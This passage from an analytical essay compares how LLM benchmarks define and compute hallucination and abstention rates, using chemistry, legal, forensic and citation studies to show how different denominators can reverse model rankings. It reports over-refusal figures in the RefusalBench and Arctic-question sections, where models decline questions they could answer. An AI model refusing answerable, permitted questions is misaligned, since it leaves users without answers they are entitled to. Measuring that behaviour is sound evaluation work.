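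A question can be unanswerable from the text, or it can have an answer that the model cannot find. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench has no separate category for questions that are answerable but too hard for the model. A model that declines a very hard mathematics problem may be behaving sensibly, yet the benchmark treats the problem as one it should answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the two cases differ. The usual method of deciding when to abstain measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. This helps to avoid wrong answers, but recognising an unanswerable question required a different signal in all five models tested. A model that answers questions about a paper needs both abilities, since the paper may lack the answer or the model may misread a difficult table.

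### When the supplied text is not enough

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that search for passages and then answer from them. They call the context sufficient if the passages contain enough information for a definitive answer, even if that answer is false. An evaluator can therefore classify a question and its passages before seeing any reply and without knowing the true answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's classifications matched people's in 93% of 115 test cases.

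They then sorted replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, which they call hallucinations. Because they report correct answers and abstentions separately, their results show how a capture rate changes when the definition of TN changes. The table gives their figures for questions that people had judged to have insufficient context. Its final column is the sum of correct answers and abstentions.

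| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 27B | 55.8% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 59.6% |

If only abstentions count, Gemini 1.5 Flash leads by more than 11 points. If correct answers count too, as in the 2024 definition of TN, GPT-4o scores higher than Gemini. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 52 of these questions, so one reply is worth almost two points. But the choice of definition alone changes GPT-4o's figure by 23 points.

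On larger standard datasets, models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training, but they also found lucky guesses at yes/no questions, passages that supplied one missing link in a chain of facts, and errors by the labelling models. Supplying text can also discourage abstention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and on 52% with them. An abstention rate from closed-book questions may therefore overstate how often the same model would abstain with a paper in its prompt.

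### Abstaining when there is an answer

A model that answered "the text does not give it" to every question would have a perfect capture rate but be useless. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, a system that always abstained would score 48.9, because 48.9% of the questions are unanswerable. The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored only 66.3, against 89.5 for people. An evaluator therefore also has to report how often the model abstains on answerable questions.

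Under RetChemQA's four labels, a question-answer pair presumably counts as an FP if the paper contains the answer but the model declines to give it. Wrong and partial answers get the same label, so excessive abstention would lower accuracy and precision, but a reader couldn't tell it from ordinary mistakes.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, show how misleading a single rate can be. They took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or the passage, for example by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. Some changes made the question unanswerable, while others were slight enough that a competent model should still answer. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those answerable questions contained deliberate complications, so it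 would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary ones.

Newer models vary just as widely. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic and used each in two forms. One form offers the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain. In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaces the correct one, so abstaining is the only right choice. Eight models answered each form three times, without access to the papers.

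When the correct answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. Astra abstained on about 74% of questions with no correct option, but this was only 11 points more than when the correct answer was available, so the 74% rate alone would overstate how well it detects a missing answer.

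Astra's frequent abstentions were not necessarily a fault. Its overall score implies that, when the correct option was present, it chose that option about 34% of the time and a wrong one about 3% of the time. It seems to have abstained mostly when it couldn't identify the answer. Wilcox and colleagues count this as false abstention because a correct option was available. A scientist might prefer an abstention to a guess, but would presumably expect far fewer abstentions when the paper is in the prompt.

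How much abstention is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore evaluates scientific question answering by coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Joren and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide which answers a system should withhold, combining the model's confidence in its answer with a label for whether the context was sufficient. This raised the accuracy of the answers given by more than five points over confidence alone, for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset at about 70% coverage. They advise against withholding every answer that lacks sufficient context, because some of those answers are correct. That advice suits a system whose users only want the right answer, but not a dataset whose answers are supposed to come from the paper.

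## Why the hallucination rate does not separate plausible wrong answers from out-of-context ones

RetChemQA's hallucination rate counts only question-answer pairs that did not come from the paper. It excludes wrong answers to questions that did, although these can be harder to spot because they concern the right material and often repeat a number from the paper. In the set of 252 papers, 141 pairs were out of context and another 141 had wrong answers to questions from the papers, but only the out-of-context pairs count toward the rate of 2.7%. The rate would have been the same whether GPT-4 Turbo had answered all 5,002 questions from the papers correctly or all of them incorrectly.

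The rate also includes pairs with nothing false in them. Twenty of the 141 out-of-context pairs have the label TN, which covers refusals, true answers from outside the paper and sound pairs that the model assigned to the wrong question type. The set contains 262 wrong or incomplete answers (141 FP and 121 FN), and the hallucination rate misses 54% of them.

GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest that wrong answers to in-context questions and out-of-context pairs don't rise and fall together, so the hallucination rate is probably not even a rough guide to both. In the original check of 265 papers, wrong answers to in-context questions made up 2.9% of the single-hop pairs, and out-of-context pairs made up 2.8%. The scores that Shi and colleagues give for their sample of 50 papers imply shares of 2.8% and 7.4%, respectively. The hallucination rate more than doubled from one sample to the other, while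 the share of wrong answers to in-context questions hardly changed.

### 140 °C or 85–150 °C

In the ZIF example from Rampal and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo pieced together the correct temperature range, 85–150 °C, but a model that read only the main text would have answered 140 °C. That wrong answer is plausible because it comes from the right procedure in the right paper. A chemist who used it for a ZIF that forms at 85 °C would overheat the mixture by 55 °C.

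The answer 140 °C would be an FP, so it would lower accuracy and leave the hallucination rate unchanged. It would also raise the groundedness score that Shi and colleagues use, because the question comes from the paper. A program that checks whether the numbers in an answer occur in the source would accept it. The same program might reject the correct answer if it searched for the whole range, because the paper never prints "85–150 °C".

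The sentence in the main text supports 140 °C, but the recipes in the supplement show that it doesn't hold for ZIFs in general, so the evaluator's judgment depends on how much of the source they read. The model never received the supplements to the Wiley papers, and an evaluator who had them could mark an answer incomplete that was complete as far as the model could tell. The judgment also depends on the question, which here asks for a range. If the model had asked for the temperature of a typical synthesis, 140 °C would have been correct.

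Mistakes of this kind may be common in chemistry. When Shi and colleagues had three models extract synthesis conditions, the models often lost or misread amounts, temperatures and concentrations but rarely got the name of a chemical wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro read "DMF–H2O mixture (v/v 1/1, 1 mL)" as 1 mL of each solvent, which doubles the volume. Claude 3 Opus gave a method for growing single crystals as the method for a polycrystalline product. Shi and colleagues suggest that models mix up numbers because similar ones appear in several places in a recipe, while a product's name tends to appear once. Their study covered extraction, so it doesn't show how often these mistakes occur in question-answer pairs. But none of them requires the model to use information from outside the paper, so a rate that counts only out-of-context pairs would not include any of them.

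### Two rates, opposite rankings

The published results for RetChemQA's two sets show how much the choice of rate can matter. The shares of FP, TN and FN pairs in the table follow from the published accuracy, precision and hallucination rate. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus accuracy.

| Share of all pairs | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| In context, wrong or incomplete (FP) | 2.9% | 1.1% |
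| Out of context, handled correctly (TN) | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Out of context, handled wrongly (FN) | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Hallucination rate (TN + FN) | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrong answers (FP + FN) | 5.2% | 1.7% |

The multi-hop set has about twice the hallucination rate of the single-hop set but only a third of its share of wrong answers. The two rates share only the FN pairs, so the TN pairs can raise the hallucination rate while the share of wrong answers falls.

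If the checked papers are typical, the full single-hop set of 48,454 pairs contains about 2,500 wrong answers and 1,360 out-of-context pairs. The multi-hop set of 41,097 pairs contains about 700 wrong answers and 2,260 out-of-context pairs. Someone who chose the set with the lower hallucination rate as training data would get more than three times as many wrong answers.

The small inconsistency in the multi-hop figures doesn't affect the ranking. If the reported capture rate of 0.841 is right, the share of wrong answers is 2.0% instead of 1.7%. These figures come from the preprint, so anyone quoting the multi-hop row should check it against the version Rampal and colleagues published in the *Journal of Chemical Theory and Computation* in October 2024.

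A smaller example comes from the same group's 2025 automated judge. To improve its instructions, Rampal and colleagues picked seven papers with an unusually high proportion of pairs that were not TP. According to their supporting information, this set has 141 TP, 7 FP, 10 TN and no FN pairs. Its hallucination rate is 6.3%, more than twice the 2.7% for the 252 papers, but its share of wrong answers is lower, at 4.4% against 5.1%. Nine of the ten TN pairs come from a single paper, which largely accounts for the high hallucination rate.

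The better rate to use depends on what the dataset is for. A TN pair does little harm in training data, because its answer is either true or a refusal, but it can be a serious defect in a test of how well models answer from papers. If the answer key contains a true fact that the paper doesn't give, a model that correctly replies that the paper lacks the answer will lose a mark.

### Six outcomes under four labels

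An answer can be correct, wrong or an abstention, and in each case the source may or may not support it, so there are six possible outcomes. An abstention counts as grounded here if the source lacks the answer. All the examples in the table except the question about ZIFs use the invented paper about porous crystals grown for 24 hours at 100 °C.

| Grounded? | Outcome | Question and answer | Label | In the hallucination rate? | Lowers accuracy? |
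|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Growth temperature? 100 °C | TP | No | No |
| In one passage | Wrong | Temperature range for ZIFs? 140 °C | FP | No | Yes |
| Yes | Abstained | Surface area? Not given | TN | Yes | No |
| No | Correct | Freezing point of the solvent? −60 °C | TN | Yes | No |
| No | Wrong | Growth time? 48 hours | FP | No | Yes |
| No | Wrong | Surface area? 1,200 m²/g | FN | Yes | Yes |
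| No | Abstained | Growth temperature? Not given | FP | No | Yes |

The hallucination rate counts a proper refusal, a correctly remembered fact and an invented surface area together. It also separates two answers that most people would group together, the 48 hours and the 1,200 square metres per gram, both of which the model made up. Only the surface area counts towards the rate, because RetChemQA first checks whether the paper covers the question, and the paper does say how long the crystals grew. The penalty for the wrong question type could add even the first row to the rate.

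Accuracy has a different limitation, because it doesn't distinguish between a misread temperature, an invented growth time and a needless refusal. All three are labelled FP and lower accuracy by the same amount. Precision is coarser still and counts every row except the first as a failure. The capture rate gives equal credit to the refusal and the remembered freezing point.

No combination of the four labels gives the share of answers that the model invented. Some invented answers are labelled FP and others FN, and the FP label also covers misreadings and refusals. To find that share, the evaluator also has to check each wrong answer for any support in the source.

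Rampal and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a question can also have a false premise. For example, a model might generate a question about why the porous crystals dissolved at 100 °C when the paper reports that they grew at that temperature. The labelling rules don't specify whether a question-answer pair is in context if its topic comes from the paper but its premise doesn't, so the hallucination rate depends on how such pairs are labelled.

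### Misread or invented

Evaluators in other fields have counted misreadings and inventions separately. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) took the files of 118 real Chinese cases, removed the official analysis and conclusion, and had four models write a report on the cause of death from what remained. Two forensic pathologists then checked every report for six types of hallucination, answering yes or no for each.

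Two of these types are close to the distinction that RetChemQA's rate obscures. Factual incorrectness covers false information, such as an organ weight that differs from the one in the file. Fabricated information covers details that are not in the file, such as toxicology results when the file mentions no toxicology. A report by Gemini 2.5 Pro contained a plausible error of the first type. It described scrapes on a dead person's thighs, knees and elbow as burns from hot water, although the tissue examination had ruled out scalding.

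| Reports containing | GPT-4o | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 27 | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| Fabricated information | 11 | 9 | 15 | 14 |

GPT-4o has more factual errors than DeepSeek-R1 and fewer fabrications, but the two counts add up to 38 for both models, so a combined score would make them look identical. A lawyer preparing to cross-examine an expert might care about the difference, since anyone with the file can check an organ weight against it, while a fabricated test leaves them wondering whether a document is missing. However, each difference is only four reports and could be due to chance. The counts are safer to use than the percentages Fu and colleagues give beside them, which imply about 85 reports per model instead of 118.

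Their categories only partly solve the problem, because factual incorrectness includes statements that contradict either the case file or forensic science in general. A misread file and a gap in medical knowledge therefore fall into the same group.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) present a finer classification of errors in answers about scientific papers in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. They started from two scientists' comments on 68 answers about the scientists' own papers. Together with a third scientist and specialists in language models and human-computer interaction, they sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. They then tried the scheme with ten more scientists, each of whom asked 12 questions about three of their own papers.

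Hallucination in this scheme is one kind of incorrect answer, separate from misinterpretation of the paper and from answers with the right general idea but wrong details. Its subtypes include invented terms, numbers, equations, page numbers and citations. When a scientist asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" and described the wrong physics. The researchers call this a hallucinated term. In another answer, the system reported differences of less than 2% in one comparison and up to 16% in another, where the correct range was 1–14%. They use this as an example of wrong details, although it could presumably also count as invented data. They allow several codes per answer, which avoids some arguments over which code applies but means that the counts for each code can't be added to get the total number of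 answers.

The ten scientists first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them with a list of questions based on the scheme. Without the list, all ten noticed misinterpretations, but only one noticed invented numbers and only one noticed invented citation details. With the list, eight found invented citation details. An expert who knows a paper well can apparently see at once that an answer misinterprets it, but may not check whether a cited page exists. Experts who label answers without such a list will probably count many misinterpretations but too few invented details.

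Martin-Boyle and colleagues report how many scientists noticed an error, not how many answers contained it, and they didn't aim to produce an error rate. They also tested only one system, built on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that is now several generations old. Their scheme is more useful as a list of things to check than as a set of twenty separate rates, which would be hard to estimate for a good model because most would be based on only a few answers.

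### Invented but reasonable

An evaluator can also ask whether unsupported content is acceptable. Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* for a teaching tool in which GPT-4o plays a patient about to have surgery. They wrote five cases with the help of another model, and four trainee anaesthetists questioned the simulated patient as they would a real one, producing 547 question-answer pairs.

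For each pair, two reviewers checked whether the model had answered. If it had declined, they checked whether the case description really lacked the information. If it had answered, they checked whether the answer came from the description and, if the model had made up the content, whether it was medically reasonable. Only made-up content that was medically unreasonable counted as a hallucination.

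The model added content from outside the description in 79 answers (14.4%). The reviewers found all 79 reasonable, so the reported hallucination rate is 0%. The model also wrongly declined four questions, for example about a patient's height and weight, and these are the only failures in the reported 99.3% rate of appropriate answers.

A rate of 0% is defensible for this tool because the researchers instructed the model to fill in minor details. A simulated patient who replied that no information was available about their diet would be unrealistic. But one of the 79 answers with plausible additions gives doses for two kinds of insulin that appear nowhere in the description. Trewren and colleagues warn that a made-up insulin regimen could lead to a wrong prescription in a real clinic, where plausible additions would count as fabrications. Counting them that way would give the same 547 answers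 a hallucination rate of 14.4%. The study reports both figures, so readers can use the one that fits their setting.

The reviewers were also generous. When asked about dental work, the simulated patient denied having any crowns, although the examination section of the case describes one. The model couldn't see that section while answering questions about the patient's history. The reviewers accepted the denial because a real patient might forget a crown. They also accepted the answer that the patient had taken no pain relief since a fall, though they called it improbable.

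The final question, whether the answer is reasonable, works less well for scientific papers. An invented patient has no true insulin dose, so reasonableness is the only standard available. But the crystals in a published paper have a true surface area, and a made-up value of 1,200 square metres per gram may be reasonable for that kind of material and still be false. A reviewer who asked only whether the value was reasonable would accept the plausible wrong answers that do the most damage. For papers, the evaluator would need to check the answer against the source or independent measurements instead.

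### Refusals and false citations

Magesh and colleagues also scored legal research tools in steps. They first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the citations of the correct answers only. A correct answer is grounded if it cites valid authority for its main points, misgrounded if the cited source doesn't support them, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. For example, a correct answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

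They combine these marks into three results. Incorrect and misgrounded answers are hallucinated, correct and grounded answers are accurate, and refusals and uncited answers are incomplete. An uncited answer does not count as hallucinated because it contains no false claim about a source.

Counting incomplete answers separately revealed large differences in accuracy that the hallucination rates did not show. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, had similar hallucination rates, roughly half that of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. But Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the 202 queries accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% and, given its hallucination rate, can have answered at most about 23% accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately, more than Ask Practical Law AI despite its higher hallucination rate.

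The design still groups different kinds of wrong answer together, because the researchers didn't check citations for incorrect answers. In a trial query, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool took the standard from a real case that described it and was still in force. Like the 140 °C answer, this one follows a genuine passage but is wrong for the question. Magesh and colleagues would mark it incorrect, just like an answer with no source. A developer would want to know the difference, because better search might fix the answer about abortion law but would do less for an invented one.

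The legal study also passes answers that are true but incomplete, which RetChemQA labels FP. The two studies would therefore score an example from Martin-Boyle and colleagues differently. Asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service, their system described one test accurately but left out the main one, from which the engineers had learned most. Because of this difference in scoring, accuracy figures from the two studies would not be comparable even if they covered the same subject.

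### The case for one number

A single figure is useful because people choosing between tools rarely want a table of six outcomes, and developers find it easier to improve one score than to balance several. Magesh and colleagues also combine false statements with false citations because either can mislead a lawyer who relies on the tool. Combining categories helps when some are rare, too. The 252 papers contain only 20 TN pairs, too few to say much about them separately. Rampal and colleagues also combined categories when they tested their automated judge, reporting one catch rate for TP pairs and another for all the rest.

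Sometimes the choice of metric does not affect which model ranks last. On the single-hop task, GPT-4 Turbo scored below both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on accuracy, precision, groundedness and capture rate.

A reader can't tell from one rate whether the others are consistent with it. A hallucination rate of 2.8% is compatible with any share of in-context wrong answers from 0% to 97.2%. Publishing the number of pairs under each label would solve this and let readers compute whichever rate they need. It would take little extra work, since the evaluator has to count the pairs anyway. It would also make mistakes easier to find. The inconsistency in the multi-hop results is visible only because Rampal and colleagues published four ratios when three would have been enough to determine all the shares.

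Readers who want one number can build it from those shares by deciding how bad each outcome is. Suppose a wrong answer has a cost of 1 and a TN pair has a cost of *c*. The cost per 100 pairs is then:

- Single-hop: 5.2 + 0.5*c*
- Multi-hop: 1.7 + 4.9*c*

The two are equal when *c* is about 0.8, so the multi-hop set is better unless a harmless out-of-context pair is at least 80% as bad as a wrong answer. Calculating the shares from the published capture rate gives nearly the same threshold. Few people training a model would set *c* that high, because most refusals are easy to delete and a true statement about chemistry is still true when it comes from outside the paper. Someone building a test of whether models stick to the paper might well set it that high.

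## Different ratios that share the name hallucination rate

Evaluators who agree on which answers are hallucinations can still report very different rates, because they divide by different totals. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 10. If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, its rate could be any of these:

| Denominator | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
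|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Attempted questions | 30 / (60 + 30) | 33% |
| Missed questions (all those not answered correctly) | 30 / (30 + 10) | 75% |

The rate over all questions is the chance that asking a question produces a wrong answer. The rate over attempted questions is the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong. The rate over missed questions is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or hedging. RetChemQA's rate depends instead on where the questions came from, so it would be 0% if a chemist had written all 100 questions from the paper.

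If the developer then improves the model so that it answers the ten declined questions correctly, and nothing else changes, the rate over all questions stays at 30% and the rate over attempted questions falls from 33% to 30%. But the rate over missed questions rises from 75% to 100%, even though the new model is better.

The rate over missed questions has the advantage that easy questions can't dilute it. If the evaluator added 100 questions that the original model answered correctly, the other two rates would drop to about 15% and 16%, while this one would stay at 75%. But it gives odd results at the extremes. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%, and a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%.

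### AA-Omniscience and the rate over missed questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, calculates the hallucination rate as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. Its benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has models answer 6,000 questions from memory. The questions are based on academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

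The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), explains why the company wanted this measure. Most tests reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. The company therefore reported accuracy, the hallucination rate, and an index that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions. The most accurate models weren't the ones with the lowest hallucination rates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second and third for accuracy, but their hallucination rates were more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest. (The article gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another.)

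According to the same article, all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than give a correct answer". This compares the number of wrong answers with the number of correct ones, so it describes the index, not the hallucination rate. A model can have a hallucination rate well above 50% and still be right far more often than wrong.

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in 2026, is an example. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy the company had measured at the time, and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Anyone who took the second figure to mean that 72.6% of its answers were false would have to explain how 67.2% were true. To convert the rate into a share of all questions, multiply it by the share the model missed:

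0.726 × (100% − 67.2%) = 23.8%

The model answered about 24% of all questions wrongly. It attempted 93.4% of them, so about 25% of its attempts were wrong. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* warns against the same mistake with Gemini 3 Flash, which had a hallucination rate of 91%.

The figures for Fable 5.1 also show how the company treats partial answers. Its announcement describes the 72.6% as how often the model attempted a response among the questions it didn't get right. But the model attempted 26.2% of all questions without getting them right, which is 80% of the 32.8% it missed. The formula on the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, probably explains the gap:

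incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

Partial answers count in the denominator but not the numerator, so they lower the rate exactly as abstentions do. If Artificial Analysis used this formula for Fable 5.1, about 2.4% of all its answers were partial. RetChemQA's labellers instead count partial answers as wrong.

A small change in a model's answers can produce a large change in its hallucination rate. The previous version, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly. From that version to the next, the hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by less than two. Accuracy rose by an equally small amount, and the two models tied on the index.

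Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in version 1.1, which omits questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

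Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score, previously called the index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, though it could be between 51% and 63% because the published scores are rounded.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge by its name, is third at 8%. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly can't exceed its rate over missed questions, so LFM3-1.7B answered at most 8% of the questions wrongly, fewer than Fable 5.2. It presumably declined to answer most of the test. To avoid rewarding such a model too much, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice the weight of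 the hallucination rate in its overall ranking.

### Leaving out the declined questions

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides by attempted questions instead. Its program picks a random person, place or thing from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

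A small language model first removes the replies that decline to answer. The program then compares each remaining reply with a Wikipedia description of the subject, by meaning and by shared words. If the two are too dissimilar, the reply counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of remaining replies. The comparison is fairly crude, and its results agreed with human judgments only 79% of the time.

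Robertson and colleagues also publish how often each of their 25 models declined, so readers can convert the rates. Only the figures for declined and attempted questions in this table come from their paper. A question counts as missed if the model declined it or described the wrong subject.

| Model | Declined | Rate over all questions | Rate over attempted questions | Rate over missed questions |
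|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 23.5% | 23.7% | 98% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 55.9% | 21.8% | 49.6% | 28% |

GPT-4.1 is slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4 by the published rate, and Kimi K2 is about twice as good as GPT-oss-20b. Dividing by all questions instead reverses both comparisons. GPT-4.1's figure goes from 11% to 97%, though its answers are the same. That change is much larger than the gap between GPT-4.1 and any other model in the published column.

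The rate over attempted questions can also make comparisons unfair, because each model is scored only on the questions it attempts. A model that declines questions about obscure subjects is scored on an easier set than one that attempts everything. If Claude Sonnet 4 did this, its 13.0% is too low for a fair comparison with GPT-4.1's 10.8%. Declining questions did little to lower GPT-oss-20b's rate, since it declined more than half and still described the wrong subject in half of the rest.

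A single paper can use two of these ratios under one name. When they discuss abstention, Robertson and colleagues report hallucination rates of 30.00% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58.67% for Gemma 2 9B, as shares of all questions. In their results table, they report 43.64% and 60.21%, as shares of attempted questions. The gap between the models is 29 points when all questions are counted and 17 points when only attempted ones are, because Llama declined to answer 31% of the questions and Gemma 3%.

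Chemists have used a close relative of the rate over attempted questions called the "hallucination drop". Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Chemistry Knowledge in Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 1,280 questions about the properties of small molecules, enzymes and crystals. They measured its capability *C*, the share of questions to which it gave a usable answer, and its accuracy *A*. The hallucination drop is then:

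1 − *A* / *C*

In the 100-question example, *C* is 0.9 and *A* is 0.6, so the hallucination drop is 33%, the same as the rate over attempted questions. The name is confusing because a larger drop means more hallucination.

The two measures differ once answers can earn partial credit. For numerical properties, the researchers turned each question into a multiple-choice one and gave 0.4 of a mark for choosing the option next to the correct one. If all 30 wrong answers in the example were near misses like this, *A* would rise to 0.72 and the hallucination drop would fall to 20%, though the model would still have picked the wrong option 30 times. Partial credit makes sense for a melting point, where being slightly off is better than being far off. But the measure then combines how often the model is wrong with how far off it is, and a reader can't recover either from the result.

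### Counting answers or counting claims

The numerator also depends on whether the evaluator counts answers or claims. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, and the claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported. A single answer with one unsupported claim among twelve has an answer-level rate of 100% and a claim-level rate of about 8%.

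If each claim has the same probability *p* of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with *k* claims has at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a claim-level rate of 2%, the answer-level rate is 2% for answers with one claim, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. A model that writes longer answers will therefore have a higher answer-level rate even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

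*KGHaluBench* shows the size of the effect in real answers. The program checks the three requested facts in each reply that passes the comparison with Wikipedia. For the larger commercial models, about 27% of the facts were wrong, but 59% of the replies had at least one wrong fact, close to the 61% expected if errors were independent. Facts that the model left out also count as hallucinated.

When errors cluster, the two rates stay closer together. A study of nursing documentation, which is not question answering, found a mean hallucination rate of 2.35% and at least one hallucination in 8.56% of samples from the same outputs. If the mean gives every sample equal weight, the hallucination rate within the affected samples averaged about 27%. A nurse who has to correct every note containing a false statement would care more about the 8.56%.

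The better rate for scientific question answering depends on how the answers will be used. An answer-level rate suits a dataset like RetChemQA, because the question-answer pairs are mostly short and whoever cleans the dataset will keep or delete each pair as a whole. For page-long summaries of papers' methods, an answer-level rate soon approaches 100% and no longer distinguishes a model that makes one mistake per summary from a model that makes ten. Neither rate reflects how serious the mistakes are, so a wrong reaction temperature counts the same as a misspelled instrument name.

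### Rates that count only references

Some studies check only the references a model gives, usually by dividing the number of made-up references by the total number of references in the answers. This is attractive because a reviewer can often find out quickly whether a paper exists, while judging a scientific explanation takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. But an answer can cite only real papers and still be badly wrong, so a low rate of this kind is weak evidence that the answers are correct.

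Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, used citations as a stand-in for hallucination in general because of this advantage. Their field, life cycle assessment (LCA), estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal, and its experts often disagree about the right answer. Seventeen practitioners reviewed answers from eleven models. According to the abstract, some models hallucinated up to 40% of their citations.

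The formula in the methods section doesn't match this description. It defines the hallucination score of an answer as *x* / *N*, where *N* is the number of citations in the answer and *x* is "the number of correct citations". By that formula, a model whose citations were all correct would have a hallucination rate of 100%. If the researchers calculated the rate this way, the figure of "up to 40%" would mean that no model got more than 40% of its citations right. They more likely meant to count incorrect citations, since the abstract treats the rate as the share of citations that are hallucinated. However, they repeat after the formula that they counted correct citations, so this isn't just one mistyped symbol. The analysis code provided with the paper should show which they counted.

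That sentence also changes the denominator from all citations to "verifiable" ones. The reviewers sorted citations into four groups: correct and relevant, nonexistent, real but irrelevant, and real but inaccessible to the reviewer. Suppose a model gives ten citations, of which six are correct and relevant, two don't exist, one is irrelevant and one is behind a paywall.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
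|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all (the printed formula) | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Correct, out of verifiable | 6 / 9 | 67% |
| Not shown to be correct, out of all | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Nonexistent, out of all (the usual formula) | 2 / 10 | 20% |

So even with the misprint corrected, the hallucination rate could be either 20% or 40%, depending on whether an irrelevant or inaccessible paper counts as a hallucination.

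The rate also depends on the averaging method. Donaldson and colleagues calculate a score for each answer and then take the mean, so every answer has the same weight however many citations it contains. If one answer gives a single made-up reference and another gives nine real ones, the mean rate is 50%, while pooling all ten references gives 10%. A model can also avoid a bad score by citing nothing, since there are then no references to check, much as it can lower its rate over missed questions by declining to answer. The reviewers separately judged that 37% of all the answers contained inaccurate or misleading information, but that figure covers every kind of task, so it need not match the citation rate.

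Evaluators can also count errors within a reference. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the title and year of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. They compared each list of names with the real one and counted three things: matches (*M*), invented authors (*H*) and real authors the model left out (*U*). From these they defined three hallucination rates:

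- HR1 = 1 − *M* / max(*M* + *H*, *M* + *U*)
- HR2 = (*H* + *U*) / (*M* + *H* + *U*)
- HR3 = 2*HU* / [(*M* + *H*)*U* + (*M* + *U*)*H*]

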